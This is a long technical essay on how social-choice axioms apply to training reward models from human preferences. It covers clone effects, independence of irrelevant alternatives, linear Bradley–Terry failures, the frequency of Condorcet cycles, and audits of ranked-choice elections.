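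In the trip example, suppose the three kinds of answer each cover a third of the space. The two mountain wordings then share a weight of one third, and beach wins again. But if beach and city have equal weights, city wins whenever the mountain answers cover more than 40% of the space, however many wordings the dataset contains. The weighted loss stops the number of paraphrases from affecting the result, but makes the result depend on how much of the embedding space each idea covers, which people's preferences don't determine.

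The proof also assumes that each person's scores for two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Whether this is reasonable depends on the embedding. Instructions to take 5 mg and 50 mg of a drug differ by one character. If an embedding placed them very close together, the proof would assume that everyone scores them similarly, even though confusing the two doses could be dangerous.

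Procaccia and colleagues tested their method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who differed in how much they valued food, art and romance. The researchers trained reward models on one dataset with added near-copies and one without. Under standard training, adding the near-copies shifted the highest average reward from romance to art. Under weighted training, the averages barely changed. The researchers defined the space of possible responses as a unit cube of embeddings and found similar results with other choices.

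This shows that near-copies can alter a trained reward model, but not how often they do. The researchers note that ordinary answers to the prompt might not divide so sharply into topics. The experiment also departed from the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires accurate vote shares for every pair, but each description appeared in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses to get more comparisons per group, but the groups would also depend on the choice of distance measure.

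### Choosing from more than two responses

Near-copies cause a different error when annotators choose the best of several responses. Developers can extend the Bradley–Terry formula to this case with a model that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959:

P(y is chosen) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(z)),

where the sum runs over all the responses on offer. Under this formula, the ratio between the probabilities of two options is the same whatever else is available. This property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem uses the same name for a condition on collective rankings, under which the group's order of two alternatives depends only on how individuals order those two.

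A standard example in transport economics shows why Luce's property can fail. Half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company adds an otherwise identical blue bus. Drivers have no reason to switch, so the car should keep half the commuters and each bus should get a quarter. But the formula keeps the shares of the car and the red bus equal, and since the two buses are equally attractive, it predicts a third for each option.

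*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with the answers "dog", "cat" and "feline" to a question about someone's favourite pet. The problem here comes from an axiomatic property of the model, independence of irrelevant alternatives. People's choices between texts don't satisfy it, because a text can have many near-equivalents.

The error can reverse a majority preference. Suppose 60% of people want a detailed answer and 40% a short one, and each query offers two detailed answers and one short one. The detailed answers split their supporters evenly, so each gets 30% of the choices, while the short answer gets 40%. Fitting Luce's formula gives the short answer the highest reward. If each query offered one answer of each kind, the detailed answer would win by 60% to 40%.

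Xu and colleagues derive the general condition for a population with two types of people, each indifferent between answers of the kind they like. Let q be the probability that the starting model writes the majority's preferred kind, and k the number of sampled responses in each query. For k of three or more, training favours the other kind if the majority's share of the population is below

(q − q^k) / (1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k).

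With k = 2, the expression equals one half, so the majority wins. With k = 4 and q = 0.8, it is about 0.66, so a 60% majority loses. The threshold rises with q, so the error is more likely when the starting model already writes what most people want.

The researchers reproduced the effect with a reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. The prompt asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones, and simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time. When each training query contained one answer from each model, the reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test comparisons. With three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer per query, accuracy fell below 50%, because the three GPT-4 answers split their 70% of the vote. Each got about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

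Xu and colleagues say that the flaw is "not pronounced" in the usual pipeline, which fits a reward model to pairwise comparisons. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers often convert rankings of several responses into pairs, which also avoids this split. The danger arises when developers change the query format or the training method but keep the formula. Inclusive learning, for example, trains a language model directly so that the relative probabilities of two responses match how often people choose each one. If the preferred idea has 10 wordings and its rival has 100, and 60% of people prefer the first idea, a model that matches every pair perfectly will produce the first idea only 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, because an idea that takes more words to express can be worded in more ways.

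### Scores tied together by features

Reward models can score unseen responses because they score features that different responses share, so a model cannot adjust one score independently of the rest. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, which they call linear social choice. Each response has a list of features x, and its reward is the weighted sum θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …. Training sets the weights θ. Each annotator also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the features, using their own weights. A reward model has this form if developers freeze a language model's internal features and train only a final linear layer.

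Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training can violate Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. The result extends to every loss that never decreases as a comparison becomes more wrong, can fall below its value at a tie, and is convex (its slope never decreases). The failure therefore isn't specific to the logistic formula.

Their counterexample has three responses and a near-copy of each. Two groups of voters disagree about almost every comparison, but everyone prefers one of the copies to its original. These two responses are so close together that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the loss, so the disputed comparisons determine the learned weights, which rank the pair the wrong way round. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the printed proof contains an incorrect set of weights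 but that the theorem can be repaired. In the proof's notation, giving the first group the weights (δ/2, 1) instead of (1, 1) produces the required ranking.

Hollender and Kraiczy isolate the cause in an example with one voter and three responses. The table uses numbers that fit their construction. The voter's weights are (0.1, 1), and training must choose weights whose squares add up to 1.

| Response | Features | Voter's score | Score with weights (1, 0) |
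|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.009 | −0.01 |

The voter prefers A to C and C to B. The weights (1, 0) are nearly optimal under the Bradley–Terry loss, yet they rank B above C. Their total loss over the three comparisons is about 1.32, while any permitted weights that rank all three responses correctly have a loss of at least 1.49. A is far from both B and C, so a large first weight makes the model assign much higher probability to the voter's two preferences for A. B and C are so close together that ranking them incorrectly adds very little to the loss. Since there is only one voter, ranking B above C violates Pareto optimality.

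Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limit on the weights as a "budget", which long or frequent differences between responses use up. Ordinary training may not limit the weights explicitly, but disagreement between people can have the same effect. If some people prefer A to B and others prefer B to A, the loss penalises a large score difference in either direction, which limits the weights. This makes the theorem more relevant to divided populations, even though the axiom concerns comparisons on which everyone agrees.

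### Larger models and more even data

The problem can persist with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, even with two features and three voters. They also prove that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if the network's parameters have a suitable finite limit.

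Both proofs fix the model's size and then construct enough responses to exhaust its flexibility. For polynomials of degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, or 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For networks, the number grows with the cube of the width. The proofs therefore don't show whether a large model would fail on a typical dataset. They also keep the features fixed, whereas developers often train the underlying language model along with the final layer, as Xu and colleagues did. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deep networks and transformers on top of frozen features.

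They do recover Pareto optimality for linear rewards by changing the data. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. If the comparisons cover every direction uniformly and all have the same length, training with a suitable convex loss satisfies Pareto optimality, provided at least two voters have different directions of preference. The guarantee extends to responses that nobody has compared, as Dai and Fleisig's version of the axiom requires.

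The proof relies on symmetry. With uniform data and weights of a given length, the loss from each voter depends only on the angle between the model's weights and the voter's. Suppose the model gets a unanimous comparison wrong. Tilting its weights towards the direction that everyone prefers, without changing their length, can reduce the angle to every voter's weights. That lowers the total loss, so the original weights were not optimal.

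Both conditions on the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example where Pareto optimality fails because the lengths vary, even though the directions are uniform. Developers could equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering the directions evenly is harder when responses have hundreds of features, and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. As with the clone weights, someone must also decide whether uniform coverage in a particular embedding corresponds to anything that matters to the people who will use the model.

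Pairwise majority consistency fails even with uniform data, although Hollender and Kraiczy question whether the axiom is desirable in that case. With two groups of different sizes, it requires the reward to match the larger group exactly. When a group grows from 49% to 51% of the population, the reward must therefore jump from one extreme to the other, even though a compromise might be better.

These results come from the November 2026 version of the paper, and other papers attribute stronger results to it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that enforces both axioms, but the November version proves that majority consistency still fails under uniform data. Nasipuri and colleagues mention the uniform directions but not the equal lengths.

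### How often a linear reward overrides agreement

Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic for deliberation. They sampled 500 questions with 2,000 statements in total, represented each statement by 768 features, and compared a linear Bradley–Terry reward with their own method.

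Their method lets each statement's score differ from the weighted sum by a correction. Linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds weights and corrections that satisfy every unanimous comparison and as many majority comparisons as the method's treatment of cycles allows. It keeps the corrections small and penalises comparisons that the weights alone get wrong. The corrected scores provably satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. But corrections exist only for statements in the dataset, so a deployed model must use the weights alone, and the guarantee doesn't cover the resulting scores.

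With the corrections removed, the linear programme's weights reversed 0.44% of unanimous comparisons and 1.72% of the other majority comparisons. Bradley–Terry reversed 2.24% and 22.71%. The overall rates imply that about a quarter of the comparisons were unanimous, or roughly 750 at six pairs per question. Bradley–Terry reversed about 17 of these and the linear programme about 3.

For these figures, the researchers counted violations on the same comparisons they had used to fit the weights. They did not test the weights on held-out questions. The four statements in each question have three independent differences between them, so 500 questions have 1,500. A linear reward with 1,500 suitable features could reproduce any set of rankings for these questions, including random ones. With 768 features, a close fit may partly reflect that flexibility rather than a pattern that extends to new statements.

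The researchers also repeated the comparison after compressing the 768 features to between 150 and 500, and the results strengthen this concern. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method reversed.

| Features | Unanimous, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous, linear programme | Other majorities, Bradley–Terry | Other majorities, linear programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.34 | 9.26 | 31.40 | 28.17 |
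| 200 | 6.70 | 8.44 | 30.20 | 26.61 |
| 250 | 6.29 | 8.04 | 29.69 | 24.73 |
| 500 | 3.34 | 5.07 | 26.35 | 16.12 |
| 768 | 2.24 | 0.44 | 22.71 | 1.72 |

Bradley–Terry reversed fewer unanimous comparisons than the linear programme in every row except the last. The better method for a developer who cares most about Pareto optimality therefore depends on the number of features, even on the training data. The linear programme did better on other majorities in every row, but much of its advantage appeared only between 500 and 768 features.

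Different aims also explain some of the gap on majorities. The linear programme treats a 3–2 vote as a constraint to satisfy, while Bradley–Terry uses the vote counts and gives a narrow majority little more weight than the minority. The researchers also limited each Bradley–Terry weight to between −1 and 1 and stopped the optimisation after at most 100 steps, which may have worsened its results. The experiment shows that a linear reward can override unanimous preferences in real data, at a rate that depends strongly on the features, but it does not establish the rate for unseen responses.

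Unanimity among five people is also weaker than unanimity in a population. If 75% of people prefer one statement, five random people will all prefer it about 24% of the time. Some of the 17 reversals may therefore involve statements that a substantial minority of the population would have preferred.

### What richer features can fix

A natural way to address these failures is to give the reward model more features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* analyses the effect by splitting a reward model's excess loss into two parts. Excess loss is the gap between the model's loss and the loss of a predictor that knows the true vote share for every pair of responses. The first part, the embedding loss, arises when the features fail to distinguish responses. The second, the agreement cost, arises when the features distinguish the responses but one score per response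 cannot reproduce the vote shares.

The paper's example is a Condorcet cycle in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. If the only feature has the same value for A and C, the model must give them equal scores and predict an even split between them. Adding a second feature allows three different scores. Matching the votes would require each response to score log 2 (about 0.69) above the next one in the cycle. But the three differences around the cycle must add up to zero, so no scores can match all three votes.

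The paper proves that, as features become more detailed, a lower bound on the first part of the loss falls and a lower bound on the second part rises. In experiments with joke ratings, sushi ratings and the chatbot benchmark MT-Bench, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features.

If a model can ignore extra features, adding them cannot raise the lowest loss it could reach with unlimited data. In the example, the best model gives all three responses equal scores with either set of features, so its total loss is the same, and the second feature only moves the loss from one part to the other. If an intermediate number of features works best, the cause must be something else, such as limited data, imperfect training or the bound that the paper places on score differences.

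The split does show which axioms a model can satisfy if it has richer features. If each person's ranking is consistent, unanimous preferences never form a cycle, so a model with enough features can always satisfy Pareto optimality on the responses it has seen. Majority preferences can still form a cycle, and then no single score per response can match all of them, however detailed the features are.

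## Estimate how often real inputs trigger a violation

The more often majority preferences form a cycle, the more a reward model loses by giving each response one score. Voting theorists have argued for decades about how often cycles and other failures occur, and they can now count them in thousands of published ballot records.

### Arrow's theorem and the profiles it needs

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that combine individual rankings of three or more alternatives into one group ranking. It proves that no rule meets all four of these conditions:

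- The rule accepts every possible profile of rankings (unrestricted or universal domain).
- The rule satisfies Pareto optimality.
- The rule satisfies Arrow's version of independence of irrelevant alternatives, so moving a third alternative in people's rankings cannot change the group's order of two others.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always become the group's.

Each familiar rule violates something on this list. The Borda rule violates independence. In the example with five people and three colours, red had 7 points and blue had 6. If the two people who rank red, green, blue move green to last place, blue rises to 8 points and overtakes red, even though nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Majority rule satisfies independence, but on some profiles it produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

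Cycles are not a problem for majority rule if the preference profiles that cause them never occur. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black described a pattern, single-peaked preferences, that rules out these profiles. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be placed on a line so that each person has a favourite point and, on either side of it, likes alternatives less the further away they are.

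Suppose five people compare a short, a medium and a long answer. Two rank them short, medium, long; one ranks them medium, long, short; and two rank them long, medium, short. Medium beats both others and long beats short, each by 3 to 2, so the majority ranking is medium, long, short.

No change in the numbers could produce a cycle, provided the number of people is odd and nobody ranks medium last. If short beat medium, everyone in that majority would rank the answers short, medium, long. The same majority would then prefer short to long, so short would beat both. The same argument applies if long beats medium. If neither does, medium beats both. With more alternatives on the line, the median person's favourite beats every other alternative. On single-peaked profiles with an odd number of people, majority rule therefore meets all of Arrow's other conditions. *Map of Elections* (2024) lists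 two further patterns, single-crossing and group-separable, that guarantee a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd.

Answers from a language model usually differ in several ways at once, such as length, tone, accuracy and caution, and people may weigh these differently. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) notes that when preferences span several dimensions, a Condorcet winner is guaranteed only under a symmetry condition that large electorates are very unlikely to meet. It adds that single-peaked preferences are sufficient but not necessary to avoid cycles, and that cycles become less likely as preferences become less random. We need data from a given population to tell whether its preferences are orderly enough to avoid cycles.

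### Arrow and Sen applied to RLHF

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem and Sen's liberal paradox to RLHF and concludes that "universal AI alignment using RLHF is impossible". Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem that no unique voting rule can train a model while treating every annotator equally, and from Sen's paradox that a democratic method can protect the private ethical preferences of at most one annotator. He recommends that developers disclose their voting rules and build models for specific groups of users.

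The theorems apply to any procedure that aggregates rankings, so no such procedure has all the listed properties on every profile. Mishra's conclusions are stronger than that. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule out equal treatment, since the Borda rule gives every annotator the same influence and respects unanimous preferences, though it violates independence. The theorem also doesn't measure how badly any rule performs on the preferences that annotators actually have. Mishra includes universal domain in the conditions of Sen's theorem but omits it from those of Arrow's, although it is the condition that developers can compare with their data.

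Sen's theorem is correct, but the conflict it describes arises only for some sets of rankings, and the rankings in Mishra's illustration don't produce it. Three outputs describe a political party: output 1 calls it fascist, output 2 denies this, and output 3 calls its agenda complicated. From best to worst, annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Mishra argues that respect for individual preferences puts 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, and that this conflicts with Pareto optimality. But the only preference the two annotators share is for 3 over 1, so the group ranking 2, 3, 1 satisfies every requirement. To create Sen's conflict, B would have to rank the outputs 1, 2, 3. B's first choice would then be the output that calls the party fascist, although Mishra describes B as strongly opposed to that claim.

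The recommendation to disclose voting rules has better support, because reasonable rules can select different outputs. In another of Mishra's examples, 30% of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3; 45% rank them 2, 3, 1; and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Counting first choices selects output 2, but eliminating output 3 and transferring its votes selects output 1, with 55%. The majority preferences form a cycle, so neither output beats both of the others.

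### How often elections produce cycles

The usual benchmark, called impartial culture, assumes that each person is equally likely to hold any ranking. Three alternatives can be ranked in six ways, so three people can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle occurs only when the three people hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, one each, or the reverse of those three rankings. Each set can be distributed among the three people in six ways, so the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 5.6%.

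For a large electorate, the three majority margins approximately follow a normal distribution in which any two margins, taken in order around the cycle, have a correlation of −1/3. The chance that all three have the same sign is

1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8%.

More alternatives make a Condorcet winner less likely. With four, the chance that there is none doubles to 17.5%.

*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) searched for Condorcet winners in four large collections of ballots. The last column of the table gives the benchmark for a large electorate with each collection's average number of options.

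| Ballots | Contests | Average options | No Condorcet winner | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States elections | 538 | 5 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 7 | 1.3% | 37% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 6 | 0% | 32% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 9 | 26.4% | 45% |

The average of nine options covers only the polls that had a Condorcet winner, so the last comparison is rough. Even so, online polls are much closer to the benchmark than political elections are. One reason is that the polls are smaller, and in a small group chance can tie or reverse a close contest. The average poll with a Condorcet winner had 33 ballots, while the average US election had about 71,000. Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* reports that Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least 10 votes and in 98.8% of those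 with at least 300.

Subject matter also affects the rate. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examined many kinds of data, including sports seasons in which each race counts as a voter. Overall, 86% of its elections had a Condorcet winner, but only 37% of those that ranked cities did. Some of the difference comes from ties rather than cycles, since in another 28% of the city rankings, some city lost no contests but tied at least one.

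Barbaro and Kurella looked for cycles in surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. They converted respondents' ratings of parties or candidates into rankings and compared every pair. They found a cycle at the top in none of the 212 parliamentary elections and in one of the 41 presidential elections, Peru's in 2011. To see whether chance could explain it, they drew 10,000 new samples from the Peruvian respondents, and about 74% of those samples contained no cycle. When they weighted respondents to correct for under-represented groups, the cycle disappeared.

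Genuine cycles exist in large electorates. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) found one in a Danish poll about preferred prime ministers and reported that earlier research had found none in large electorates. Drawing on the literature, Barbaro and Kurella identify two national elections that probably had a cycle, Denmark's in 1994 and the United States' in 2016.

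The two American cycles in Todd and Volić's data depended on narrow margins. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. In a 2022 Oakland school board election, the margins were 557, 299 and 46.

### What audits of ranked-choice elections found

A rule can also fail when there is no cycle. Ranked-choice voting, as American cities use it, repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfers each of their ballots to its next surviving choice. Theorists have long known that it can fail to elect a Condorcet winner and can violate monotonicity. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) searched 182 elections for such failures.

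| Failure | Elections |
|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner lost | 2 |
| Raising the winner on some ballots would have made them lose | 3 |
| Lowering a loser on some ballots would have made them win | 2 |
| Removing losing candidates would have changed the winner | 3 |
| Some voters would have got a better result by ranking fewer candidates or staying home | 1 |

All the failures in the table come from just four elections. The researchers included only contests where no candidate had a majority of first choices, since these failures cannot happen otherwise. They estimate that at least 100 other contests had a majority winner, and including those would lower the rates further. But the search for monotonicity failures could have missed some, because no known test is exact for incomplete ballots.

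Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor this way in 2009. Among the last three candidates, Kurt Wright had 3,297 first choices, Bob Kiss 2,982 and Andy Montroll 2,554. The rule eliminated Montroll, whose ballots then helped Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. Yet on the same ballots, voters preferred Montroll to Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and to Wright by 4,597 to 3,668.

Burlington's election also violated monotonicity. Suppose 750 of Wright's supporters, 450 who listed only Wright and 300 who ranked Kiss second, had moved Kiss to first place. Wright would have fallen to 2,547 first choices, seven fewer than Montroll, so the rule would have eliminated Wright instead of Montroll. Montroll would then have gained enough of Wright's remaining ballots to beat Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927, so Kiss would have lost because of the additional support.

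The Alaska special election for the US House in August 2022 had a similar structure. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, had 75,787 first choices; Sarah Palin, a Republican, had 58,974; and Nick Begich, also a Republican, had 53,810. The rule eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin. But Begich would have beaten Palin by 101,217 to 63,621 and Peltola by 87,888 to 79,446. (These totals come from adding up the ballots that Graham-Squire and McCune list. Their text gives Begich 93,052 votes against Peltola, which doesn't match.)

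If 5,400 people who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed home, Palin would have finished last and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 82,488 votes to 79,446, so those voters would have got their second choice instead of their third.

In both elections, the Condorcet winner had the fewest first-choice votes among the final three candidates. This kind of failure happens only when a broadly acceptable candidate stands between two rivals with more devoted supporters. An average over all elections understates the risk where that pattern is common.

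Some failures are much more frequent. In 95 of the 182 elections, the winner's final total was less than half of all ballots cast, because many ballots ranked neither finalist. *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox* (2025) studied whether an election's ballots could be divided into two groups that would each elect the same candidate, even though that candidate lost the full election. Such a division was possible in 19 of 132 real elections with three candidates (14.4%). This is the same kind of failure as a violation of population-consistency, but the divisions are hypothetical, and real districts may never vote that way.

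Replacing the rule to prevent a rare failure may make a more common one more frequent. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (Fox and Bruyns, 2025) tested five versions of the Borda rule on 421 American elections. All five are immune to monotonicity failures, but compared with ranked-choice voting, they more often gave some voters a reason to shorten their ballots or rank a compromise candidate first.

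### What reformers did with the evidence

Graham-Squire and McCune conclude that failures of this type are of little practical concern, but they warn that even one can have large consequences, citing Burlington's repeal of ranked-choice voting after its 2009 election. The timing of the repeal alone doesn't prove that voters were objecting to a violated axiom.

Supporters of different voting reforms have cited the low rates. Landsman, in *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area So Far*, written for the reform group FairVote, defended ranked-choice voting because it had always elected the Condorcet winner there. That record ended with the 2022 Oakland election, which had no Condorcet winner. The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government cites the rarity of cycles in support of electing the Condorcet winner directly, with a backup rule for the few elections that have none. Barbaro and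 Kurella describe cycles as one of the two main objections to such methods, and their survey results weaken that objection. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy analysed about 4,000 real elections and found that ranked-choice voting and Condorcet methods both performed best.

### Whether bad profiles survive small changes

Counting violations requires data, which may not exist for a new system. Smoothed analysis is a theoretical alternative that doesn't assume all rankings are equally likely. It starts with the worst-case set of preferences and changes it slightly at random. If the violation almost always disappears, it depended on a coincidence, but if it survives, a real population with similar preferences would probably trigger it too.

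Lirong Xia applied the method to voting in *The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020). In Xia's model, the adversary chooses each voter's probability distribution over rankings from a permitted set, and each vote is then drawn independently. Xia proved that, as the number of voters grows, the worst-case probability of a Condorcet cycle either shrinks exponentially or does not vanish, depending on which distributions the set contains.

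Suppose 300 people divide equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, so each majority in the cycle has 200 votes. If each ballot has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random ranking, each majority falls to about 195. The cycle almost certainly survives, because a majority disappears only at 150. The Minneapolis cycle is much more fragile. If random rankings replaced 1% of its roughly 9,000 ballots, Worlobah's 15-vote lead over Arab would reverse about one time in eight, making Arab the Condorcet winner.

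Bailey Flanigan, Daniel Halpern and Alexandros Psomas used a closely related model in *Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice Revisited*. They count an axiom as effectively satisfied if, for every starting profile, it holds with high probability after noise is added. They found that the known results may require an extremely large number of voters under some realistic kinds of noise. This is a serious limitation for language-model training, where a panel may have only a handful of annotators.

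### Why cycles can be near-certain among annotators

Against this record of rare cycles, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With at least three labelers and n responses,

P(some cycle exists) ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The result holds if all rankings are equally likely. It also holds under a Luce model, in which each response has a weight and each labeler builds a ranking from the top, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between two fixed positive limits, and the constants then depend on those limits and on the number of labelers.

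The convergence is therefore exponential. In another paper by the same five researchers, Xiao and colleagues cite the result as saying that the probability approaches 1 "polynomially". Liu and colleagues do give a polynomial rate, but for the probability that a Condorcet winner exists with three labelers, which falls roughly as 1/√n.

The rate is exponential because the responses can be divided into separate groups of three, and under either model the rankings within one group are independent of those in another. With three labelers and equally likely rankings, each group avoids a cycle with probability 17/18. For n responses, where n is a multiple of three, the chance that every group avoids a cycle is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of a cycle is therefore at least 5.6% for 3 responses, at least 43% for 30 and more than 99% for 300.

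Part of the gap between this theorem and the election data arises because the theorem counts any cycle, even one among responses that nobody would choose, while most election studies count only contests with no Condorcet winner. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one response beats all three members of a cycle. A reward model cannot match every majority preference in that case, but it can still rank the best response first. Barbaro and Kurella found four elections with a Condorcet winner and a cycle among the other candidates.

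The number of responses also matters. The limit of large n is relevant to the whole space of possible responses, but CoVal's annotators rank only four per prompt, and the theorem's bound is not very informative for so few.

The theorem's meaning depends most on the distribution it assumes. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers response i to response j is λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log λ as the reward, so if the weights differ, the population's majority preferences contain no cycle and a reward model can represent them exactly. The cycles appear only because a small panel's preferences differ by chance from the population's.

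For example, if three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, three random labelers produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, and 101 labelers produce one less than 0.1% of the time. Adding responses eventually brings cycles back for a panel of any fixed size, because more and more responses are nearly tied. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods cannot fully capture human preferences. Under their Luce model, this is true of the panel's majority votes but not of the population the panel represents.

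The case against reward models is stronger if the population has cyclic preferences. Liu and colleagues estimate by simulation that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle. That figure assumes every division is equally likely, which may not be true of real populations. Liu and colleagues also cite Kurrild-Klitgaard's Danish poll as evidence that cycles occur in practice.

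Few studies report how often cycles occur among people who have all ranked the same model responses. About a quarter of the online polls had no Condorcet winner, and they are a useful comparison because they also involve small groups and several options. Annotators may also produce cycles more often than voters because responses sampled from one model often resemble each other, while political candidates usually try to distinguish themselves. Similar responses make close contests more common.

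*Beyond Arrow* (2026) shows how frequent cycles can become with few voters and many alternatives. It treats measures of performance, such as accuracy, running time and output length, as voters that rank language models. For each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, it searched every set of three measures out of six and found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. A subject counts if any three models form a cycle, so the figure is not the chance that a particular comparison is cyclic. The cycles don't come from random rankings, because the measures can conflict, as when an accurate model is slow.

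Researchers who build preference datasets disagree about whether the cycles they find are real. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles improved results on several tasks, and inferred that most were noise. That inference is weak, because consistent data may be easier to train on even if the discarded cycles were real. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes cycles to near ties between similar answers, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and groups of annotators with conflicting preferences.

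A developer can test these explanations by having the same people rank the same responses, then resampling the people as Barbaro and Kurella did. If a cycle disappears in many of the resamples, it may come from near ties, and a larger panel would probably remove it. If it persists, that is evidence of a lasting division in the population, and more labels would measure the division more precisely without removing the cycle.

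## Check what noisy preference labels can support

Resampling annotators can show whether a majority cycle is likely due to chance, but it assumes that each label reflects the annotator's preference. Theorems about axioms also assume that people's preferences are known. A training set contains only people's answers, often one per person, so whether a guarantee about preferences extends to the trained model depends on what those answers measure.

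*Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) points out that people can disagree because some are mistaken about a common truth or because they want different things. When annotators disagree about whether a proof is correct, some of them are mistaken, but when they disagree about how blunt a reply should be, they want different things.

### When disagreement is error

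If there is a true ranking, a sensible rule returns the ranking that makes the observed votes most probable, called the maximum-likelihood estimate. Computing it requires a noise model, an assumption about how errors arise. Condorcet proposed one in the eighteenth century. Each voter orders each pair of alternatives correctly with the same probability p, which is above one half, and errors are independent. A voter whose answers form a cycle starts again. Then

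P(vote, given the true ranking) ∝ ((1 − p)/p)^d,

where d is the number of pairs that the vote orders differently from the truth. Multiplying over voters adds up the exponents, so the best estimate is the ranking with the fewest disagreements in total. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates. Peyton Young gave the general solution in 1988 and showed that it matches a rule John Kemeny had already proposed.

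For the five people and three colours, the ranking blue, red, green has four disagreements with the votes, and red, blue, green has five. If p is 0.7, the votes are 2.3 times as probable under the first ranking as under the second.

A different noise model favours red. In Conitzer and Sandholm's model, each extra Borda point a ballot gives the best alternative doubles the probability that a voter casts that ballot. Red has seven points and blue six, so the votes are twice as probable if red is best. Using maximum likelihood to choose between Borda and Condorcet therefore requires knowing how people make mistakes.

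Rules that violate population-consistency, such as the Copeland rule, are not the best estimate under any noise model with independent, identically distributed errors, because if two independent bodies of evidence each support a conclusion, they must also support it together. Without independence this argument fails, since Conitzer and Sandholm show that every rule is then the best estimate under some noise model. Independence is doubtful when annotators follow the same written guidelines, because they may misread them in the same way.

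Nobody knows the exact noise model for a real group of annotators, so *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* (Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) looks for rules that recover the true ranking under many noise models as the number of votes grows. For each of three standard measures of distance between rankings, two families of rules do this whenever rankings further from the truth are less likely. One family consists of the rules that satisfy pairwise majority consistency. Rules in the other family rank x above y whenever, for every k, more voters place x than y among their top k. Borda belongs to this second family because an alternative's Borda points are the sum of those counts.

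If disagreement is independent error of this kind, Borda's violation of pairwise majority consistency matters less as votes accumulate. Borda and the rules that satisfy this axiom converge on the same ranking, so profiles on which they differ become rare.

The number of votes needed still depends on the voting rule. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that, under Condorcet's noise model, the number grows only logarithmically with the number of alternatives for rules with pairwise majority consistency, and that no rule can do fundamentally better. For plurality, which counts only first choices, it grows exponentially. With ten alternatives and p at 0.7, only about one voter in 1,500 ranks the ninth-best alternative first, and one in 3,600 the tenth-best. Plurality therefore needs thousands of votes to tell those two apart, although 70% of voters order them correctly.

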